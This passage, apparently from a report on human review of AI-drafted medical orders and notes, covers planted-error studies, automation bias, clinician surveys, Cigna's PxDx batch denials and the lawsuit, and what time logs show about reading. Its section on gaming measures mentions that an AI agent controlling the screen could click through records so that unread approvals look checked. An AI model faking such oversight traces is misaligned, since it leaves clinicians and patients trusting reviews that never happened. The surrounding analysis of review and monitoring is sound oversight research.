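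Like these alerts, an identity prompt is nearly always unnecessary, but it doesn't seem to lose its effect as quickly as that comparison suggests. Two years after the New York emergency departments introduced their delay, orders for the wrong patient were still about 25% below the original rate, compared with 30% at first. Re-entry also gets faster with practice. In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, it initially added 6.2 seconds to a session, but only 4.0 seconds for people more familiar with it.

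The main worry about putting a prompt on every edit is therefore the number of prompts. Adelman's prompt appeared once per session and covered several orders for one patient. An AI system that puts 60 drafts for 40 patients in a doctor's inbox would need at least 40 identity prompts, or more than four minutes of typing at 6.6 seconds each. If the doctor also had to enter each dose and indication, she would have good reason to find a tool that filled in the answers for her.

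### Which edits justify re-entry

Re-entry is worth the extra effort when a mistake would do serious harm before anyone could undo it, one field would reveal the mistake, and the approver can know that field's value without reading it from the draft. Few edits meet all three conditions. The table is a judgment based on these conditions and has not been tested as a policy.

| Edit | What the approver types | Where she gets it |
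|---|---|---|
| First order for a patient in a session | Initials and year of birth | Her knowledge of whom she is treating |
| Insulin, an opioid or a tenfold change of dose | The dose she intends | Her own decision, before she sees the draft |
| New bank account for a supplier | The account number | A call to the number already on file |
| Lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg, in the right chart | Nothing | |
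| Corrected postcode | Nothing | |

Some evidence counts against checking selectively. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug (95% interval 2.11 to 18.6). But units that did no double-checking didn't differ reliably from those that checked everything, which would be strange if selective checking caused the errors. Units with many errors may have introduced selective checks in response, or may report more of what goes wrong.

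A photograph of the patient at the top of the chart requires no prompt and takes the doctor no extra time. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of a retract-and-reorder event in a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the chart had a photograph. The study did not randomise the photographs, so patients who had them may have differed in other ways, but adding them to previews takes so little effort that a hospital could reasonably do it anyway.

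Limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time is another sensible idea that failed when tested. US federal guidance recommended this limit to hospitals in 2016. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to that limit or to a limit of four, and found no reduction in wrong-patient orders (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.90 to 1.20).

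A hospital can test its own prompts on AI drafts in the same way, by randomly assigning doctors to prompts and counting the orders they approve, withdraw and soon place again for a different patient or at a different dose. It would first have to check that its search includes AI drafts. The searches that Spector and colleagues describe exclude orders created by computers, so they could miss these drafts, depending on how the hospital labels them.

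## Doctors approving AI-drafted text that contains errors

Typing a patient's initials can show a doctor that she is in the wrong chart, but it doesn't help her find mistakes in the text she is approving. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how often doctors find such mistakes. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a *planted error*, a mistake that researchers insert to measure how often reviewers catch it.

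Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors:

- One draft misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous AI drafts on average, and only one doctor caught all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each erroneous draft unchanged.

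For each of these drafts, at most nine doctors (45%) sent the text unedited, but at least 13 missed the error, so at least four must have edited the text and left the error in. An edit in the log is therefore weak evidence that a doctor checked the facts.

Nineteen of the 20 doctors sent at least one reply with an error. In a survey after the task, 15 of the 20 said the drafts were safe to use and 18 said they trusted the AI's performance.

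These numbers are rough because the study had only 20 doctors. A miss rate of 65%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. The study also included only one example of each kind of error, so it can't show whether doctors tend to miss misspelled drug names or only missed this one. The doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for a reply, though knowing that researchers would look at their edits may have had the opposite effect.

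It is also unclear how many of the errors the AI caused, because all 20 doctors worked from drafts and nobody wrote replies from scratch for comparison. A doctor who didn't know the current vaccination advice would probably have got it wrong without a draft too. Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the ketoacidosis error, since a primary care doctor should recognise that condition.

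### Doctors who did catch errors

Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had a better result in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft included a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted these details, and the least experienced left them in.

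Nobody planted this error, so it is more realistic than Biro's. But the doctors had written up the same patient by hand earlier that day, so they had a good chance of remembering that there was no splint. A doctor reviewing a draft about a patient she last saw months ago would have much less memory to rely on. The result also covers only one error, and five out of six is 83%, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 97%.

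Song and colleagues also had three other doctors rate the notes without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the raters scored the unedited AI drafts slightly higher than the edited versions for correctness (4.45 against 4.38) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first viewing of a case, and the raters didn't agree closely on correctness. The results therefore don't show that editing did harm. Editing improved the notes mainly by making them more concise, and didn't make them measurably more correct.

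Records from real clinics show that clinicians change the substance of AI drafts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at one Californian health system. They found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which they grouped into 713 edited passages.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
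|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and laboratory orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical terms and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Tone or degree of certainty | 7.2% |

One passage can belong to several rows. A clinician corrected "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg, and others changed "due to" to "likely due to" where the AI draft had overstated the certainty of a cause.

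People who make such corrections are clearly reading at least part of the draft. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that contained edits, so their figures can't show how many notes clinicians accepted unchanged. They also didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. The edits show only the mistakes that somebody noticed, as did the translators' saved edits in the tests of guarded commits.

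Doctors also leave many drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of their AI-drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors say in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply.

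Such low use doesn't look like blind acceptance, but doctors may not have read every draft they left unused, because the New York software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. For patients, the share of sent drafts that still contained an error would matter more, which low use doesn't measure.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

Suppose the patient on lisinopril tells her doctor that she fainted on Sunday. The AI writes in its note that her blood pressure is still high, she takes her tablets every day, and the doctor is raising the dose to 20 mg. All of this is true, but the note omits the fainting, which is the best reason not to raise the dose.

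O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has no statement to compare with her memory or the chart. A doctor can check a splint that the draft invented, but if the draft leaves out a faint, she has to think of it herself and then notice that the note doesn't mention it. Reading more slowly won't help much if she has only the draft in front of her.

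The review reports invented statements in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes, and omissions at a rate of 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. The percentages have different bases, and a transcript is usually much longer than the note. The table below uses a hypothetical visit with a 200-sentence transcript and a 30-sentence note.

| | Invented statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number in the visit | 0.44 | 6.9 |
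| Share that could change diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected | 44% | 16.7% |
| Expected number of serious ones | 0.2 | 1.2 |

An invented statement is more likely than an omission to be serious, but on these assumptions the visit would produce about six times as many serious omissions as serious invented statements. If the note were as long as the transcript, the two kinds of serious error would be about equally common.

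Clinicians also leave things out of notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that in direct comparisons AI omitted less than clinicians did but invented more. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 AI drafts, then checked the notes that six doctors had written by hand about the same cases. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes, the doctor had left out the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items weren't critical to safety, which may be right for most of them. But the other 15 notes did include the item, so some doctors thought it worth writing down. The audit checked the edited notes for the invented splint but not for the omitted items, so it doesn't show how many of those doctors put the item back when they edited the AI's draft.

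A second program could make some omissions visible by comparing the transcript with the note and showing the doctor "Mentioned in the visit, not in the note: fainted on Sunday". She would then have a statement to judge, as with the splint. But the second program might miss the same thing as the first, and if it listed seven items for every visit, doctors would soon dismiss the list as they do other alerts.

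People also seem to catch more errors when the text is visibly wrong. O'Kane and colleagues cite work in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Older dictation software often turned a misheard word into nonsense, which is easy to spot. Current AI tends to write fluent sentences even when the facts are wrong.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

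*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and Dratsch and colleagues measured it in a radiology experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls their result the clearest experimental estimate.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

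| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column shows that judging reviewers by their usual results can be misleading. When the suggestions were right, the three groups were within three percentage points of each other, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have had no reason to think the experienced radiologists were safer. The difference appeared only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time.

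The experiment can't be used directly to estimate how often doctors catch errors in chart notes. Rating an image is a different task from checking a paragraph, and 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would accept. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident text could make automation bias worse than a bare number does, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

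### What clinicians say about their own checking

Surveys can reach many more people than experiments, but they record only what people say they do.

Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026). Of these, 141 used an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, and 14% rated the errors they saw as significant to critical. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the generated notes, 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Still, 80% said the scribe saved them time on documentation.

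GPs can report only the errors they notice, so a GP who missed every error would give the same answers as one whose scribe made none. The respondents were also volunteers, and 86% of the scribe users had the same product, Heidi Health.

Users in the survey reported more errors when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complicated history (35%) and when the patient's first language wasn't English (31%). Drafts written in these situations may need closer checking.

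Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 56 staff members at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, who used AI for documentation at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT. The staff estimated that they checked 70.3% of AI outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Almost two-thirds had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

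Staff who trusted the AI more said they checked less of its output, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had come across a serious error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who hadn't. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors, and the survey can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether staff skipped routine letters, which might be sensible, or skipped whatever arrived at the end of a shift.

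The true share is probably lower than 70%, because people asked about a duty tend to overstate how well they fulfil it. Even reading the draft line by line would miss the patient's faint. Stoiacovici and colleagues therefore recommend checking a draft against the source record instead of reading it for plausibility.

### "Verify" without a definition

Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents in English from regulators, government bodies and health systems. Thirteen dealt directly with AI scribes, and their central safeguard was verification by the clinician. The documents differ on what verification consists of.

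The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants the clinician to confirm that the notes are "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner wants the software to flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. The Royal Devon hospitals in England tell patients in a leaflet that clinicians will always review the notes. Other organisations list errors to watch for, such as "does" turning into "does not".

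None of this settles what the doctor should compare the draft with. It could be her memory, the transcript, the recording, the chart or the patient's own account. Few of the documents say how long the comparison should take. Suppose three doctors each receive the note that omits the patient's faint. One reads it for sense, one compares it with what she remembers, and one reads it beside the transcript. All three could say that they verified it, but only the third is likely to find the omission. (The US hospital guidance from 2009, which requires authors to verify that their entries are accurate, leaves the same choice open.)

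The vagueness is probably due to the time that checking takes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would spend almost two hours editing. Listening to the recording of a 15-minute visit at normal speed takes another 15 minutes, so requiring doctors to do it would make the scribe pointless. Atiku argues that guidance should define a reasonable standard of verification and that clinicians should have protected time for it.

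Atiku calls the arrangement a "drafting fiction", a term that doesn't imply bad faith. The text counts as a harmless draft until the clinician authenticates it, and then becomes her professional record, including any remaining errors. A single researcher chose and coded the documents, which show what institutions ask for, not what clinicians do. However, readers can easily confirm that the definition is missing from the wording Atiku quotes.

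Guo and colleagues suggest teaching clinicians to check the riskiest details first: drug names and doses, tests and procedures, patient identifiers, and how certain the note sounds about a diagnosis. To catch omissions, a hospital could ask doctors to list the most important things the patient told them before they open the draft.

### What a planted error measures

A hospital can measure how well its own doctors check drafts by repeating Biro's method, which is to plant known errors and divide the number caught by the number planted. The resulting catch rate applies only to the doctors, kind of error and software version tested. Doctors might catch 80% of wrong doses but only 20% of missing allergies, for example, so a single rate for all errors would mostly reflect which kinds the hospital planted.

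The catch rate, combined with an estimate of how often real drafts are wrong, gives a rough count of the mistakes that get through. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked for omissions, hallucinations and other errors in 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had helped create. Suppose a similar review found a wrong dose in 2% of drafts. Out of 10,000 drafts, 200 would have a wrong dose, and at a catch rate of 80%, 40 of those would enter the record.

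The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. A planted tenfold overdose is easier to notice than the AI's recurring error of copying last year's dose. Error frequency also matters, and Biro and colleagues, who put errors in 22% of their drafts, warned that people become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. If only one in 200 real drafts contains an error, doctors who have just encountered four errors in 18 drafts may be more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

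Planted errors are probably most useful for comparing preview designs. A hospital could randomly assign doctors to two versions of the preview, one with every changed dose in bold, and plant the same errors in both. Any bias from the choice of errors would then affect both groups.

They are much less useful for judging one approval. Let *q* be the share of drafts that doctors read, and *d* the chance that a doctor who reads a draft catches the error in it. If nobody catches an error without reading, the catch rate *c* is:

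```
c = q × d
```

The test measures only the product, so very different habits can give the same result.

| Drafts read (q) | Errors caught when read (d) | Catch rate (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 89% | 80% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% |

Since *d* can't be more than 100%, a catch rate of 80% shows, within sampling error, that the doctors as a group read at least 80% of the planted drafts. It doesn't show which drafts they skipped, and those could all belong to one doctor or to everyone's last half hour.

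Measuring what share of errors each doctor catches takes a long time. If a doctor catches about 80%, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points takes around 60 planted errors. A doctor who reviews 60 drafts a day, with a planted error in one of every 100, would need 100 working days to see 60 errors of just one kind. The software may have changed by then. Atiku cites a report on tests in south-west England in which suppliers' accuracy varied over time because they kept updating their algorithms.

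Even if a doctor catches every planted error, the test can't show whether she read a particular draft that had none. Catching a planted overdose at 10:00 is good evidence that she read that draft, but it doesn't show whether she read the lisinopril change she approved at 10:02, and the hospital can't go back and plant an error in it. A missed error doesn't prove that she skipped the draft either. Some of Biro's doctors edited the text around the mistake, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed most of the wrong suggestions even though they had to rate every image.

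### Planting errors in live charts

The most realistic test would put errors into the drafts that doctors review every day, without telling them which drafts contain errors. It would also be the most dangerous, because a doctor who missed a planted error would approve it for a real patient.

To keep planted errors out of the record, the commit program can refuse to write planted drafts even after a doctor approves them. With a guarded commit, which links the doctor's version to the AI's draft, the program can refuse any version that descends from a planted draft. A list of the planted drafts' hashes would not catch edited versions. If the doctor corrects a comma but leaves the wrong dose, her version has a new hash that isn't on the list.

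No such block covers what the doctor does with the information before she approves the draft. She may read "potassium normal" in a planted draft and tell the patient so, or phone the ward with the wrong dose. She may also copy a sentence into another note, where the program can't trace it. The correct order has to wait until the test is over, which matters if the patient is in pain. If the block fails, the hospital will have caused the harm it was trying to measure.

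The test might also change doctors' behaviour after it ends. A doctor who finds a strange dose could assume it is another test and not report it, when it is actually the first sign of a software fault. If managers use the results to discipline people, doctors will have a reason to warn each other about the planted drafts.

Testing doctors on a copy of the record system avoids most of these problems. Song and colleagues did this with past cases and a working imitation of the hospital's screens. No patient can receive the wrong drug because of the test, but the doctors know they are being tested, so they probably catch slightly more errors than they would in normal work. A hospital could bring the test closer to normal conditions by running it in short sessions between real tasks, with a realistic number of errors.

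Companies can more easily test whether clerks catch errors in payments, because they can plant an error that does no damage. For example, a company can replace the account number on a supplier's invoice with the number of another of its own accounts. If the clerk misses the error, the payment only moves money between the company's accounts. The accountant then reverses the entry and pays the supplier.

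## Insurance denials signed in seconds: what time logs show

Most systems already record when someone opens a draft and when she approves it, so measuring review time takes less planning than planting errors in drafts. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

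The software behind the denials, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much simpler than the AI systems that draft orders and notes. But the doctors' task was similar, because the software prepared a decision that took effect once they signed it. ProPublica pieced together how it worked from company documents and interviews with former employees:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it accepts each one.
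2. After a patient has had a test, the software compares the claim with the list.
3. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary.
4. A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

"It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

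Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing the pain in his bones. The test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by a medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

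The usual review of a claim, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often paid small claims without checking them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. He defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny. In 2014, the company estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

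### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. A spokesperson told Becker's that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*).

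Members of Cigna plans sued in California in July 2023. In its formal answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Cigna gave its fullest account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another.

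The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the plaintiffs themselves said that doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that even if the plans gave Cigna wide discretion to interpret their terms, those terms could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

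That is probably the clearest statement by a court that a genuine sign-off may not amount to a decision. But at this stage the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' account was true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review anything. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms entitling them to the money. He allowed the claim that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests to proceed, along with part of a claim under California's unfair competition law.

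Three of the six plaintiffs lost their remaining claims because Cigna had no record of sending them a particular letter. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces this letter and that Cigna had none for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary, so the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. A missing record can therefore be strong evidence if someone can vouch that the system always creates one.

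By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and lawyers in this case and a similar one in Connecticut were jointly questioning its staff. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October, Cigna members asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. This appears to be the same case. Nobody has yet established in court how long the doctors spent on each claim.

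### A ceiling that needs no time log

ProPublica did not explain the basis for the documents' figure of 1.2 seconds. The former doctor's estimate of ten seconds for 50 claims equals 0.2 seconds per claim, so the two figures may measure different things. For example, one may cover only the final click.

The number of denials gives a rough check that doesn't depend on any clock. The busiest director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had at most:

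```
40 days × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds = 1,152,000 seconds
1,152,000 ÷ 121,000 claims        ≈ 9.5 seconds per claim
```

The same calculation gives about 14 seconds per denial for a colleague with 80,000 denials and 18 for one with 63,000. Longer working days would raise these figures a little. A doctor who knows the coverage policies by heart might compare a diagnosis code with a procedure in nine seconds, but she could not also open the patient's file and consider whether this patient was an exception.

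Cigna's defence therefore supports its list better than it supports its doctors' signatures. If the list is medically sound, applying it to a mismatched claim may take very little judgment, and Cigna's doctors could have made the medical judgments when they wrote the list. The record should then name the rule and who wrote it, as with any standing permission, because a letter signed by a medical director suggests that she considered the patient's claim herself.

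More time might not have helped much. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. Van Terheyden's blood result, the most important fact in his case, was in a file that the process didn't require anyone to open.

### Reading 300 words

Suppose an AI system drafts a 300-word note to go with the change in Maria Garcia's lisinopril, and the doctor has to read the note before she approves both. At 240 words a minute, an unhurried speed for an adult, that takes 75 seconds. To be generous, allow for a doctor who can read 600 words a minute:

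```
shortest reading time = 300 words ÷ 600 words per minute = 30 seconds
```

| Time between opening and approving | Most she could have read at 600 words a minute | What the time supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 12 words | She didn't read the note on this screen |
| 20 seconds | 200 words | She didn't read all of it, but may have checked the dose |
| 75 seconds | All of it | She had time to read it |
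| 20 minutes | All of it | She had time to read it, or to go for coffee |

A reviewer can't have read the text if the logged time is too short to read it in. A longer time doesn't prove that they read it, because the screen may have been open while they were on the phone. The 20-minute entry is therefore no better evidence of reading than the 75-second one, and it may be slightly worse, since few people need 20 minutes to read 300 words.

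Unless the log covers all the time the doctor had the text, even the short times don't rule out that she read it. She may have read the note an hour earlier, or on a colleague's screen. If 260 of the 300 words are the same in every note, she may need to read only the other 40, which takes four seconds at the faster speed. Whoever sets a threshold should count only the words that are new to the reader and include the time from earlier viewings.

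### Dividing a batch by its length

When a doctor approves 50 notes together, the log may show only when she opened the batch and when she signed it. Dividing the time by 50 gives an average that can mislead in either direction. Here are two invented batches of 300-word notes:

| | What the doctor did | Time in the log | Average per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | Spent 20 minutes on each of three difficult notes and 150 seconds on the other 47 together | 62.5 minutes | 75 seconds |
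| Batch B | Read every note during the morning, then opened the sign-off screen and signed all 50 | 10 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

Batch A's average time per note is exactly what careful reading would produce, but the doctor had only about three seconds for each of the 47 notes. Batch B's average looks worse than the reported Cigna average, although she read everything. Recording the time for each note would correct the misleading average in Batch A. For Batch B, the log would also have to include her earlier reading.

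If the log does cover all the reading, the total time still sets a limit on how many notes she could have finished. When each takes at least *m* seconds and the whole batch took *T*:

```
notes read in full ≤ T ÷ m
share read in full ≤ average time ÷ m
```

At 30 seconds or more per note, the reviewer could have read at most 20 notes completely in the ten minutes she spent on a batch of 50. She therefore left at least 30 partly or wholly unread, but the calculation doesn't show which ones.

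The same limit applies to the 1.2-second Cigna average. If that figure is right and covers everything the doctors did, and comparing the codes on a claim takes at least five seconds, they could have compared them on at most 24% of claims. If a proper review takes at least 30 seconds, they could have properly reviewed at most 4%.

### Scrolling, opened records and edits

A system can also record the approver's actions in more detail. Each trace in the table supports a narrower conclusion than "she reviewed it".

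| Trace | What it supports | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| She never opened the preview | She didn't read it there | She may have seen the same text elsewhere |
| She scrolled to the end | All the text appeared on her screen | Scrolling takes a second, and a large monitor may not need it |
| She opened the source record | She could have compared the draft with it | She may have opened it for another reason |
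| She edited the draft | She read the words she changed | She may have missed an error elsewhere in it, as some of Biro's doctors did |
| She rejected the draft | She objected to something | She may simply have recognised a duplicate |

Logs of which source records the reviewer opened are probably the most useful of these. If a doctor opens the preview at 10:05, looks at the latest potassium result at 10:07 and approves the dose at 10:09, the order suggests that she was checking the draft. Opening the result at eight, on her morning round, would suggest much less. An investigator can learn more from a source that nobody opened, just as from a very short review time. A medical director who never opened a patient's file can't have relied on anything found only there. However, some screens show recent results beside the draft, so a reviewer can read them without opening anything.

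A hospital would need to validate these traces before relying on them. An observer can sit beside doctors with a stopwatch and compare the times with the log. If they agree, the hospital knows that a doctor logged as spending ten minutes in a chart really spent ten minutes in front of it. But the observer can't see whether the doctor read anything. To test that, the hospital would need to measure something closer to comprehension, such as by asking the doctor about the draft right after she approves it.

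The log's rule for idle time needs testing too. Suppose the log stops counting after 30 seconds without a key press or mouse movement. It would record only 30 seconds for a doctor who sat still and read for 75, but it would count an entire phone call as reading if the doctor kept nudging the mouse. Without a cut-off, it would count a lunch break as reading.

Successful appeals can reveal wrong decisions, whether or not anyone read the claim, but only in cases that somebody disputes. According to ProPublica, when a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents about PxDx, the committee's chair noted that patients appealed about one in five prior authorisation refusals in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within Medicare). About 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't cover PxDx, and people probably appeal their strongest cases. Cigna expected only 5% of patients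 to appeal PxDx denials, in which case appeals would provide no evidence about the other 95%.

### When the measure becomes a target

Cigna already measured how fast its medical directors cleared PxDx cases and gave them monthly scorecards showing their speed, ProPublica reported. Comparing doctors' speed with their colleagues' gives them a reason to clear cases faster, regardless of the policy on careful review.

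Reversing the target wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose an insurer requires at least 30 seconds per claim. A doctor can open a batch of 50, answer her email for 25 minutes, and sign. Before the rule, the log would have recorded 1.2 seconds for each approval, which was good evidence that she hadn't read the claims. Now it records 30 seconds for each, which looks like careful work, so the insurer can no longer use the log to detect unread approvals, which was the log's only use.

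A compulsory pause may still prevent some mistakes, as it seemed to in the New York emergency departments. But when the software makes every reviewer pause, the pause is no longer evidence that any of them examined the case.

The other traces are just as easy to fake. Doctors who know that the hospital counts opened records can click through the laboratory results before approving, and an AI agent that controls the screen can do it for them. If a hospital kept its thresholds secret, staff would probably work them out after the first few warnings, and disciplining people under a rule they have never seen is unfair.

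Monitoring also burdens the people being watched. A log detailed enough to show scrolling and pauses shows nearly everything a doctor does at her desk, including how long she was away from it. Reviewers who rely on the log will also misjudge people who work differently. A doctor who prints long notes appears not to read them, and so may a blind colleague whose software reads the text aloud without scrolling. Someone who asks the ward pharmacist about a dose may check it better than either of them and leave no trace in the log.

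Investigating the log also takes time. If 200 doctors each approve 60 drafts a day and the software flags 5% as too fast, someone has to investigate 600 approvals. At five minutes each, that takes 50 hours for each day of approvals.

A more modest use of the time logs seems better. The hospital can record when each draft was opened and approved, look for doctors or shifts with many approvals too fast for anyone to have read the draft, and have a colleague recheck a sample of those approvals against the charts. If the cause is a queue of 300 drafts at the end of a shift, managers can shorten the queue. Doctors also have less reason to game a measure if it leads to a smaller workload rather than a warning.

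### Laws that require more than a signature

Some laws already required insurers to give claims real consideration when Cigna's doctors signed these denials. California's insurance regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds would comply. Maryland's insurance regulator said medical directors would have trouble meeting that state's requirements if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

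The plaintiffs in California also rely on section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code. Under this section, only a licensed physician or other health professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case may issue a denial on grounds of medical necessity. The section contains little about how they must reach that decision.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added to the same section a rule that an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other professional must make that decision by considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. Because the rule covers any "other software tool", it would matter less whether PxDx is an algorithm. If nobody opens the patient's file, the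 process would be hard to reconcile with the duty to consider the patient's history, unless the reviewer received that history some other way.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each claim or prior authorisation individually, using independent medical judgment, before an insurer denies it as not medically necessary. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, which would include software. The law regulates the review, so a director who had read 50 claims one by one could arguably still sign the denials together. European payment rules, by comparison, let a payer approve a batch of payments without opening the list of payees.

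State laws like these also have limited reach because many large US employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves, and federal law largely exempts such plans from state insurance rules.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is mainly a rule about design. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which few laws mention by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

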